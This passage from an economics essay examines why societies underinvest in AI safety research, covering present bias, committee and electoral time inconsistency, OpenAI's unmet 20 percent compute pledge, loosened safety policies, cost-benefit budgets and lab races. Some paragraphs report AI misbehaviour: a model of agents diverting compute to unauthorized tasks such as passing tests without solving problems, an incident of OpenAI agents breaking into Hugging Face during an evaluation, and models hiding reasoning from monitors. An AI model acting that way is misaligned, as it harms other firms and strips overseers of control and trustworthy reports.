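A patient planner accepts more risk because early use shows whether the technology is safe, which benefits everyone later. That knowledge is a forward good, and selfish generations supply too little of it. Giving the old an equal vote doesn't fix this. They share the danger but get none of the benefit, so the technology is always used too little.

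These results depend on the catastrophe being temporary. Pitsuwan also considers permanent damage, which is much closer to an existential catastrophe. In that case, the formulas imply that generations always take more risk than the planner would. With a discount factor of 0.7, they use the technology when $p$ is below a threshold between 10 and 15 percent, while the planner's threshold is 6 percent.

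The model doesn't include safety research. Because $\lambda$ is constant, a generation can choose whether to use the technology but can't pay to make it safer. The model is more relevant to how quickly to deploy AI than to how much to spend on research.

### Does greater danger weaken the incentive to prevent it?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it. Let $m$ be an individual's chance of dying in a given year and $M$ the chance of human extinction. Selfish people multiply a benefit one year away by $(1-m)(1-M)$, because they must survive both risks to enjoy it. A family of constant size multiplies it by only $1-M$, because children replace the people who die, but extinction would kill the children too.

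For such a family, a benefit 30 years away keeps 74 percent of its value if $M$ is 1 percent a year, but only 21 percent if the family raises its estimate to 5 percent. Investing in a railway then looks much less attractive.

Impatience caused by extinction risk can't explain much of today's underinvestment. In the model, a risk makes people impatient only if they believe in it, and Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians mostly act as if extinction risk were zero. Other sources of impatience also look much larger. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33 percent a year, though estimates varied widely. Adding 1 percentage point to that would change little.

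A more basic difficulty is that safety research is meant to reduce the risk of extinction, whereas a railway doesn't affect it. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe an intervention will lower the risk. The exception is large, because hardly anyone would fund safety research without believing this.

Whether the paradox holds depends on the kind of danger and how much of it research removes. If the risk of extinction is $M$ every year, humanity can expect about $1/M$ more years. The table uses invented risks and assumes that a family values each of those years equally, discounting only for the chance that humanity won't reach it.

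| Danger and effect of research | Initial risk | Expected years without research | With research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk, halved | 1% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Annual risk, halved | 5% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Annual risk, cut to 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Annual risk, cut to 0.1% | 5% | 20 | 1,000 | 980 |
| One-time risk, halved, then 0.1% a year | 2% | 980 | 990 | 10 |
| One-time risk, halved, then 0.1% a year | 10% | 900 | 950 | 50 |

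The paradox holds in the first two rows. Halving a permanent 5 percent risk gains less than halving a 1 percent risk, because the remaining 2.5 percent would probably end humanity within decades anyway. Even so, 20 more years for everyone would justify a very large research budget. In the other rows, greater danger makes research more valuable. Gan's scenario, in which all the danger falls within 18 months of rapid progress, resembles the last two rows. Growiec and Prettner can describe the paradox here and still call investment in AI safety imperative in *The Economics of p(doom)* because there they consider removing the risk altogether.

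Delay strengthens the paradox. If research takes ten years to reduce the risk, an annual risk of 1 percent means about a 10 percent chance that humanity will be extinct before the results arrive. At 5 percent a year, the chance is 40 percent. People who come to believe the danger is high therefore have good reason to spend more on safety research overall, but to prefer research that will be ready soon.

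## The view that societies plan to invest and then put it off

A company can sincerely plan to spend more on alignment research next year, then put it off for another year when the time comes, even if its leaders care a great deal about the people who would benefit. Economists call it time inconsistency when people make a plan for later and then prefer to drop it when the time comes, although they have learned nothing new.

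### From one person's plans to a nation's savings

Robert Strotz (1955) concluded in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally won't keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. One of his examples is champagne on his birthday, September 26. If the date matters to him only because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches, but if he cares less about it because it is far away, he will care more as it gets closer, and his plans may change.

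Strotz proved that people who reconsider a plan will stick to it only if they discount the future at a constant rate. If they discount the near future at a higher rate than the distant future, they plan to start saving next month, then put it off for another month when next month comes. He called this the "mañana effect". He noted that the US Army gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which attracted people who wanted the security of army life but preferred to delay starting it.

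Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied the idea to successive generations. In their formula, generation $t$ values the future as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the wellbeing a generation gets from its own consumption, and $\delta$ is the steady discount factor between one generation and the next. Present bias means that $\beta$ is below 1, which reduces the weight on all later generations by the same proportion. (In Barro's formula for families, $\beta$ was the steady weight on one's children, which is closer to $\delta$ here.) If $\beta$ is 1, a generation weighs itself against its children exactly as it weighs its children against its grandchildren. If $\beta$ is lower, it wants its children to save more for the grandchildren than the children will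 choose to.

Present bias can arise even when people care about all their descendants. Suppose a generation puts a weight of 0.4 on its children's overall wellbeing, 0.16 on its grandchildren's, 0.064 on its great-grandchildren's, and so on. The children's wellbeing already includes their concern for the grandchildren, so the grandchildren count twice, and their consumption gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.32. The weights on the three generations' consumption are then 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, which match the formula with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.8. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, show that no weights of this type can make $\beta$ equal to 1. Barro's families avoid the problem because they care directly only about their own children.

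David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) used Phelps and Pollak's formula to study how individuals save. Economists now apply the formula to people, governments and generations.

### A project that never starts

Suppose safety research costs 6 now and yields 8 a year later. Let $\beta$ be 0.7, with no other discounting. Starting now is worth

$$-6 + 0.7 \times 8 = -0.4$$

so it looks like a bad idea. Starting next year looks much better, because both the cost and the benefit are in the future:

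$$0.7 \times (-6 + 8) = +1.4$$

The decision-maker therefore plans to start next year. When next year comes, the cost is immediate and starting is worth −0.4 again, so the research never happens.

Steady impatience would not lead to broken plans. Someone who discounted every year by a factor of 0.7 would value starting the research now at −0.4 and starting next year at −0.28. Because both values are negative, that person would never plan to do it.

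Present bias explains why societies delay modest projects better than why they neglect extremely valuable ones. If the research yielded 60 instead of 8, postponing the cost for a year would still seem to save 1.8, the difference between 6 and 0.7 × 6. But if the delay also reduced the benefit by 5 percent, the loss would be 3, which counts as 2.1 today. That exceeds the 1.8 saved, so starting now would be better. A company that receives only 8 of the 60 might still delay, so present bias is more harmful when most of the benefit goes to others.

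This formula also doesn't penalize long-horizon research in particular. With no other discounting, a benefit in one year and a benefit in thirty years both count for 0.7. Any extra penalty for the longer wait comes from $\delta$. Present bias makes people put off anything that takes money or effort now and brings a benefit later, including routine maintenance.

Estimates of the strength of present bias vary widely. *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) cites one study that found a short-term discount rate of 15 percent and a long-term rate of 3.8 percent, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.9 over a year. Another found short-term rates between 11 and 91 percent and a long-term rate of 0.1 percent, which implies a $\beta$ between about 0.5 and 0.9. Many people also make consistent choices in simple laboratory tests. These studies measured individuals, but groups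 usually decide research budgets.

### Knowing that one will procrastinate

Strotz distinguished people who expect to keep to their plans from people who foresee that they won't. Foresight makes no difference in the example above, since starting now looks worse than never starting, but it can matter a lot when delay is harmful.

Suppose that research costs 5 and would yield 8 if it started in 2027, but that each year's delay reduces the benefit by 1 because some of the harm happens first. With a $\beta$ of 0.7, the project looks like this:

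| Starting year | Benefit | Value when that year comes | Value as seen a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| 2028 | 7 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| 2029 | 6 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| 2030 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |

In 2027, a funder without foresight values starting that year at +0.6 and starting in 2028 at +1.4, so it waits. In 2028 it values starting immediately at −0.1 and starting the next year at +0.7, so it waits again. By 2029 the project no longer looks worthwhile at any date. A funder with foresight knows in 2027 that nobody will want to start in 2028, so it sees that the research must start now or never, and starts it.

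Strotz described two ways to deal with the tendency to put off planned investments. People can limit their later choices with a commitment device, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which he called "consistent planning". Both require people to recognize the tendency. A funder who has missed the same target three years in a row and still describes it as next year's priority probably hasn't recognized it.

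### Consistent people in an inconsistent group

A committee can be present-biased even if none of its members is. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) attributes this to differences in patience among the members. Suppose two people discount steadily, one with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. If they count equally, the group gives a benefit one year away a weight of 0.70, the average of their discount factors. It gives a benefit two years away a weight of 0.53, the average of 0.25 and 0.81.

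The group therefore discounts by 30 percent over the first year but by only 24 percent over the second. The impatient member gives distant benefits very little weight, so the patient member largely determines how the group compares one distant year with another. Suppose research costs 10 and yields 14 a year later. Starting now is worth −10 + 0.70 × 14 = −0.2 to the group, while starting next year is worth −7 + 0.53 × 14 = +0.42. The members agree to start next year, but next year they will agree to wait again. Throughout, the patient member supports the project and the impatient member opposes it.

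Jackson and Yariv prove more generally that if members of a group differ in patience, any method of combining their preferences will be time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator or sometimes overrides a unanimous choice. Under majority voting, the group can also prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, so that the order of the votes decides the outcome.

The reversal depends on the members having equal influence each time they decide. If they had agreed at the start that the patient member's influence would grow each year, in line with the weights 0.5 and 0.9, they would start the research next year as planned. Few committees would accept such a rule, but a long fixed term for the member responsible for research might have a similar effect.

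Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked people to choose payments for others who differed in patience. Three-quarters of the people choosing showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time. About a third acted as if they cared only about total welfare, and the rest also cared about how evenly they shared it. A board that fairly represents shareholders, staff and the public could behave the same way, so replacing procrastinators with more disciplined people may not help much.

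### Governments that may lose office

Elections can create present bias even among perfectly patient politicians. Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson showed in 1989 that a conservative government expecting a free-spending successor may borrow heavily, because the debt will force the successor to spend less. In a 1990 model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, two parties disagree about what public money should buy. Each borrows while in office to fund its own priorities before its rival can spend the money. Borrowing rises as the parties disagree more or the government becomes less likely to be re-elected.

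These are models of debt, but the reasoning also applies to research. Suppose a party has an even chance of holding office in any later year. It thinks a dollar spent by its rival does 40 percent as much good as a dollar it spends itself. A dollar in this year's budget then counts as 1, and a dollar in any later budget counts as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The party has a $\beta$ of 0.7 even though it is not impatient. Research that costs 6 today and saves the government 8 next year is again worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4.

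Delay is tempting even if both parties value the research equally. If the research costs 6 and its benefit is 8 whoever is in office, starting now is worth 2 to the government. Waiting a year seems to be worth 8 − 0.7 × 6 = 3.8, because the government has only a 0.7 chance of having to pay for the research itself rather than leaving the bill to its rival. But if the government expects its successor to wait as well, it does better to start now. Public spending plans that reach past the next election could encourage false confidence that someone else will pay.

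### Making it easier for successors to continue

A present-biased government can also influence its successors by making the right decision more attractive to them. In *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, Harstad (2020) argues that leaders should invest more in technologies that encourage later leaders to invest too. His main application is climate policy. Cheaper solar panels lead later governments to cut emissions because doing so is in their own interest, whereas better drilling equipment has the opposite effect.

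If next year is the last chance to do the research in the earlier example, which costs 6 and yields 8, next year's leaders will refuse, because it is worth −0.4 to them. If today's leaders pay for tools that reduce the cost to 5.5, starting next year will be worth +0.1 and the research will happen. The tools therefore make the whole project possible, which is worth 0.7 × (8 − 5.5) = 1.75 today. Someone who assumed the research would happen anyway would value the tools only for the saving of 0.5, which counts as 0.35 today. Harstad measures the gap between these two values as the subsidy that would lead a naive investor to make the investment a farsighted government wants.

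Harstad finds that under most forms of declining discount rates, basic research deserves the largest subsidies because it affects every later step, from applied research to building equipment and using it. The result doesn't hold for the simple $\beta$-$\delta$ formula, in which the discount rate falls only once, so it depends on how people's discounting actually changes over longer periods. Harstad also estimates that time inconsistency could justify subsidies about as large as those justified by ordinary externalities.

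Interpretability may have this property, since Olah's early work on neurons made it easier for later researchers to decide that auditing a model was worth the effort. But tools that make AI systems easier to understand might also make them easier to improve. That would encourage later leaders to spend more on capabilities as well as on safety, and weaken the case for the extra subsidy.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

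OpenAI's 2023 promise to its alignment team looks like a clear example of a company making a plan and then abandoning it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade. It set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning such AI within four years, the same period the promise covered.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that its computing power came from the company's normal budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what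 OpenAI actually spent*.

The promise was vague enough to make delay easy. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The amount was also fixed in 2023, so it would get easier to provide as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.7 percent of the total three years later. A procrastinator would put off providing most of it until the end, but so might a sensible planner who expected computing power to be plentiful by then.

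New information is a poor explanation for the early refusals. The announcement had said that research priorities would "evolve substantially" as the company learned more, so new findings were a reason to use the computing power differently rather than withhold it. After the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for closer testing of current models and less emphasis on theories about future ones. They may have sincerely changed their minds, but the team had already been short of computing power for months.

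Competition explains the refusals better. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chips used to train or run a product bring in customers now, and OpenAI's rivals were building products too. But OpenAI was already competing with them when it made the promise. If its leaders expected the pressure and still thought they would resist it, their later refusals look like present bias as well.

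A change in who had power also mattered. Sutskever, a co-founder, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and stopped working at the company. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. Five of them said the team's shortage then got worse, although one insisted it had existed from the beginning. This resembles the models of political turnover, except that Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the promise and when it disbanded the team.

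In a 2024 letter, members of the US Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honor its 20 percent promise and, if not, what share it was spending on safety. That August, Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say that many teams would contribute, but to aligning superhuman AI. Counting all safety work makes the promise much easier to keep, because that could include work OpenAI would do anyway to make its products reliable.

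The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule. Proving present bias would require evidence that its leaders really planned to provide the computing power and repeatedly moved the date. They might never have intended to give the team that much. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and a large promise helps recruitment. Competing demands and an unenforceable promise are enough to explain what happened.

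### Safety policies that companies loosened

AI companies have also revised promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing for severe risks and guarding against them. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment.

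This is a response to competition, and OpenAI wrote it down before using it. A company that wants strict safeguards only if its rivals have them acts consistently when it relaxes its own after a rival does. The clause could still weaken safety, because every company can wait for another to go first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a version without that unilateral commitment. It argued that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe, and that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved harder to interpret than it had hoped.

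Strotz's definition counts a broken plan as inconsistent only if events turned out as expected. If Anthropic had expected other companies or governments to adopt similar rules, their failure to do so was new information. If it had expected to face this competition alone, the change is closer to giving up a resolution once it becomes hard to keep. Outsiders can't easily tell which it expected, but the original commitment lasted less than two and a half years, and long-horizon research often needs much longer.

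Companies sometimes make large sacrifices for safety right away. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Altman explaining in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put safety off. But a present-biased organization would also act once a problem threatened its current models, so the pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would pay for research that matters in ten years.

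### Commitment and flexibility

People who foresee their own procrastination will sometimes pay to prevent it. *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy* (Laibson, 1996) fits a model of present-biased consumers to survey data and finds that these consumers would give up nine-tenths of a year's income to get government incentives to save.

Delaying withdrawals can be enough to protect an investment. Laibson compares hard-to-sell assets, such as pensions and houses, to the goose that laid golden eggs. Suppose a research fund holds 6, which its managers can withdraw for other purposes only with a year's notice. Using the money for research now yields 8 next year, worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 today. Withdrawing it gives them 6 next year, worth 4.2 today, so they choose research. If they could spend the 6 elsewhere immediately, it would be worth more to them than the 5.6 from research,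 and they would withdraw it.

Getting the money into the fund is harder. Paying 6 today for research that yields 8 later is worth −0.4, as before. Today's decision-maker may find it attractive to promise payment from next year's income, but Laibson gives two reasons to doubt that such a contract would hold. First, next year's decision-maker can renegotiate it. Second, American courts generally award compensation for losses but refuse to enforce penalties, and an outsider who merely agreed to hold the savings has no loss to claim if they never arrive. The people whom alignment research might protect in 2060 are not parties to the contract. A large gift or a windfall avoids this difficulty because the money can go straight into the fund.

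Strotz thought that people commit themselves less often than his theory suggests because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Suppose a funder can make a binding promise to spend 6 next year on research that will yield 8, but new discoveries may make the research worthless first. If the chance that it stays useful is 90 percent, the promise is worth

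$$0.7 \times (0.9 \times 8 - 6) = +0.84$$

today. At 70 percent it is worth −0.28, and the funder would do better to make no promise. The break-even point is 75 percent. Research on a particular method for aligning today's models might easily fall below that over ten years.

An exit clause can help, but only if someone other than next year's managers decides when it applies. If an honest outside panel cancels the research when it becomes worthless, the promise is worth +1.26 at 90 percent and +0.98 at 70 percent. If the managers decide, they have a reason to announce that the science has changed even if it hasn't, because they would rather keep the 6. Fiscal rules with emergency exceptions have the same weakness if the government that wants to spend more also decides what counts as an emergency.

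Another compromise is to fix the amount of money and leave the choice of projects open. OpenAI's promise took this form, but it had no clear schedule and no outside party to enforce it. A fixed amount can still be wasteful if the whole field becomes less important or has too few good researchers to use the money.

Strotz also suggested that people make good decisions about their own future as long as the decisions don't take effect too soon. He would trust someone to decide now how much to save starting in a couple of years. A legislature could similarly vote today on research budgets that begin in two years. The cost would not be immediate, but most of the voters would still be paying taxes when the spending began. A vote on budgets that begin in 25 years would be easier to win, but much of the money would come from people who had no say.

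## The view that the living underinvest even in their own safety

An AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, so they have a reason to pay for safety research even if they care nothing about later generations. Some economists and philosophers argue that this selfish reason alone would justify spending far more on it than the world does now.

### What avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth

Governments put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they will together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

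Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual American output per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4 percent of output to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he accepts that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

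The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. Research that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much, so the right budget depends heavily on how well the research works.

### From a risk to a budget

In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The period of danger lasts ten years in the baseline, and extinction can happen once, at the end. If $x$ is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the chance of extinction is

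$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly money works. Jones starts with a risk of 1 percent, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The person stops spending when another dollar of consumption is worth more than the extra chance of survival it could buy. These are some of Jones's results:

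| Case | Best budget, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

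The budget falls slightly when spending is very effective, because less money is needed. It falls to zero if effectiveness drops to a fifth of the baseline, or if the risk is only 0.1 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that gave no weight to future generations and used different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The budget averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent of output in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

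### Does the baseline budget pay for itself?

These budgets are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value per statistical life they are based on. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 at that value.

The problem appears to be one of units. The model credits the person with ten years of spending on safety but subtracts only one year's worth of lost consumption. If all ten years of cost count, the first dollar in the baseline returns

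$$0.69 \times 0.5 \times 1\% \times 122 \approx 0.42$$

or 42 cents. The first number is the rate at which early spending reduces the removable risk, and the second is the removable share. The last is the value of a person's remaining life ten years from now, measured in years of consumption and discounted to today. Since later dollars return even less, the best budget is zero. The same correction brings most of the simulated budgets to zero as well.

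Spending is still worthwhile on selfish grounds if the risk is higher or research works better. With Jones's other baseline values, it becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best budget would be about 8 percent of output a year. Counting a single future generation would justify spending almost 3 percent of output even at a risk of 1 percent, so concern for successors matters more here than Jones's own figures suggest.

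### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI risks instead of a share of output. They expect the measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and judge that the measures would lower the chance of one in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

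A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would save about 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion.

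Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, but the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is weak because no measurement supports it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their assumption is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion of American spending would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much.

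The test is of little use for judging AI research in particular, because AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package. The benefits of that part would match its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This low bar makes a budget of that size look sensible. But when Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that the world spent less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Philanthropists would spend the full $10 billion in under six years at the rate they expect to give in 2026.

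### Why some estimates are much higher

*The Economics of p(doom)* puts the acceptable price of removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction at 87.5 percent of consumption, every year forever. In this calculation, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the share a planner would give up to remove a risk $p$ is

$$1 - e^{-p\,(\ln C_0 + g/\rho)}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate that advanced AI brings (30 percent a year) and $\rho$ is the discount rate (3 percent). $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of the least a person can survive on.

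The promise of enormous wealth accounts for part of this price, since the same formula gives 66 percent without any growth. The published results also fit a value of about 47,000 for $C_0$, which would mean that someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. With a multiple of 100 instead of 47,000, and no growth, the price falls to 37 percent.

This planner isn't selfish in Jones's sense either. Nearly half of the wellbeing at stake comes more than 40 years after AI takes over, when many of the people now paying would be dead. The results are therefore a stronger argument for spending by a society that cares about its future than for spending by people who care only about themselves.

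The planner's attitude to risk matters even more. In the calculation above, the planner would accept a 45 percent immediate risk of extinction to develop the technology. If extra wealth matters less and less to the planner, at a rate the paper considers realistic, the planner would refuse any such risk above 0.28 percent. Whoever decides may not share the public's attitude, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take such risks.

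### What stops the living from protecting themselves

In a May 2026 lecture at the University of Tasmania, published on the Australian Treasury ministers' website, Andrew Leigh lists five forces that keep spending on survival too low. One is that future people have no say. The other four would hold back even a generation that cared only about itself: countries leave the cost to one another, innovators profit more from making technology powerful than from making it safe, nobody knows the true risk, and politicians get little credit for prevention.

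Countries have a reason to free ride because a safer world protects all of them. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They cautiously estimate that it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country wouldn't pay for it alone. A group of countries could split the bill and all benefit, but each would benefit more if the others paid. Individual citizens have a much stronger incentive to free ride than countries do.

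Companies can sell a more capable model, but much of the benefit of safer AI goes to rivals and the public. Market forces do limit some misaligned behavior. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. In the model, if agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, so an agent that cares partly about profit diverts less.

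This discipline weakens when diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. A single firm's AI barely changes that risk, so each investor takes it as given, and in Pinter's simplest economy this leads investors to build too much AI. Extra spending on checking what agents do may not help, since it raises wages and makes useful work less profitable again. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking can leave people better off, but firms have to do it together.

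Pinter also gives a two-sector example in which the market builds too little AI in one sector. To estimate the size of the problem, he asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion for now. An AI model's guess is weak evidence about how AI will behave, so the paper is more useful for explaining how market discipline could fail than for predicting when it will.

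### Rivalry

Competition can make a company move faster even when doing so endangers the company itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. Each lab considers its own possible loss but ignores the others'. In Gan's 18-month scenario, racing leaves a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent.

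More safety research does much less on its own. If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

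Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed the scenario assumed. The model therefore illustrates what strong rivalry could do but can't establish how strong the rivalry is. In a different model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment whether to race or pause. They can end up racing even if safety improves almost as fast as capability possibly can.

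Some evidence suggests that rivalry changes how people behave. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their willingness to take risks did not fully explain this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would divert time and money from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

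*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors will expect a return, which gives both companies a reason to keep improving their models. Some people told Mills that human determination would make AI safe, and others pointed to the threat of legal liability. Liability should encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

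All of this is conflict among people alive at the same time. At least one laboratory experiment has measured such conflict separately from conflict between generations.

### Voters who never see the disaster that didn't happen

Leigh points out that people can see a government respond to a crisis, but successful prevention looks like an ordinary year, which leaves the government with no visible achievement. Voters also have little reason to study global dangers, because one vote hardly affects them.

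Recent experience may not change this. Shulman and Thornley note that a proposed American spending bill originally included $2.7 billion to prevent pandemics. Congress dropped the money before passing a version of the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, while Covid-19 was still killing Americans. American voters had seen the danger themselves, and $2.7 billion was tiny compared with the trillions the pandemic had cost.

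The risk from AI is even harder to judge, because there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate the odds. An Australian household, by contrast, can learn that its chance of a fire is about 1 in 300 a year, and an insurer can use that figure to set a premium. Leigh argues that deep uncertainty is a reason to do more when a mistake would be irreversible, but uncertainty also gives a reluctant government an excuse to wait for better evidence.

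### When harm would arrive, and to whom

Whether the people who pay for safety research also benefit from it depends on how soon the danger comes. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task. The earliest is 2027. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. A model from 2022 gave 2040, and a survey of AI researchers published in 2024 gave 2047.

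The table shows who would bear the loss if extinction came in each of those years. It uses a simplified population in which everyone lives to 80 and the number of births is constant. If extinction came after $t$ years, people alive in 2026 would bear a share $\left((80-t)/80\right)^2$ of the lost years of life. After ten years, this share is 77 percent, close to Shulman and Thornley's 80 percent.

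| Year of catastrophe | Share of the loss borne by people alive in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 98% |
| 2032 | 86% |
| 2040 | 68% |
| 2047 | 54% |
| 2082 | 9% |

People alive today would bear most of the loss at every forecast date. The two forecasts with the latest dates are also the oldest, so they deserve less weight than the Metaculus figure. On these timelines, conflict among people alive today explains a shortfall in safety funding better than indifference to people not yet born.

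Events in 2026 also suggest that harm from AI is already a concern for people alive today. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Pinter cites the attack as an example of one firm's AI harming another firm. Mills reports that new models reveal less about how they reach their answers, which makes them harder to monitor. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The break-in is good evidence that agents can already escape their developers' control, but weak evidence about when a catastrophe would kill everyone.

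Powerful AI could also arrive soon but do its worst damage much later. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers systems that start with the right goals but can't correct them as circumstances change. In one scenario, this leads to extinction 50 years after AI takes over. If AI took over in 2032, extinction would come in 2082, the last row of the table. Research to prevent it would mainly benefit people who haven't been born yet, so the living would have much less selfish reason to fund it.

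The living don't benefit equally either. In the simplified population, about a quarter of people are now over 59 and would die of old age before a catastrophe in 2047. A selfish 65-year-old taxpayer would gain nothing from preventing it, no matter how much a 20-year-old would gain.

### How far the figures can stretch

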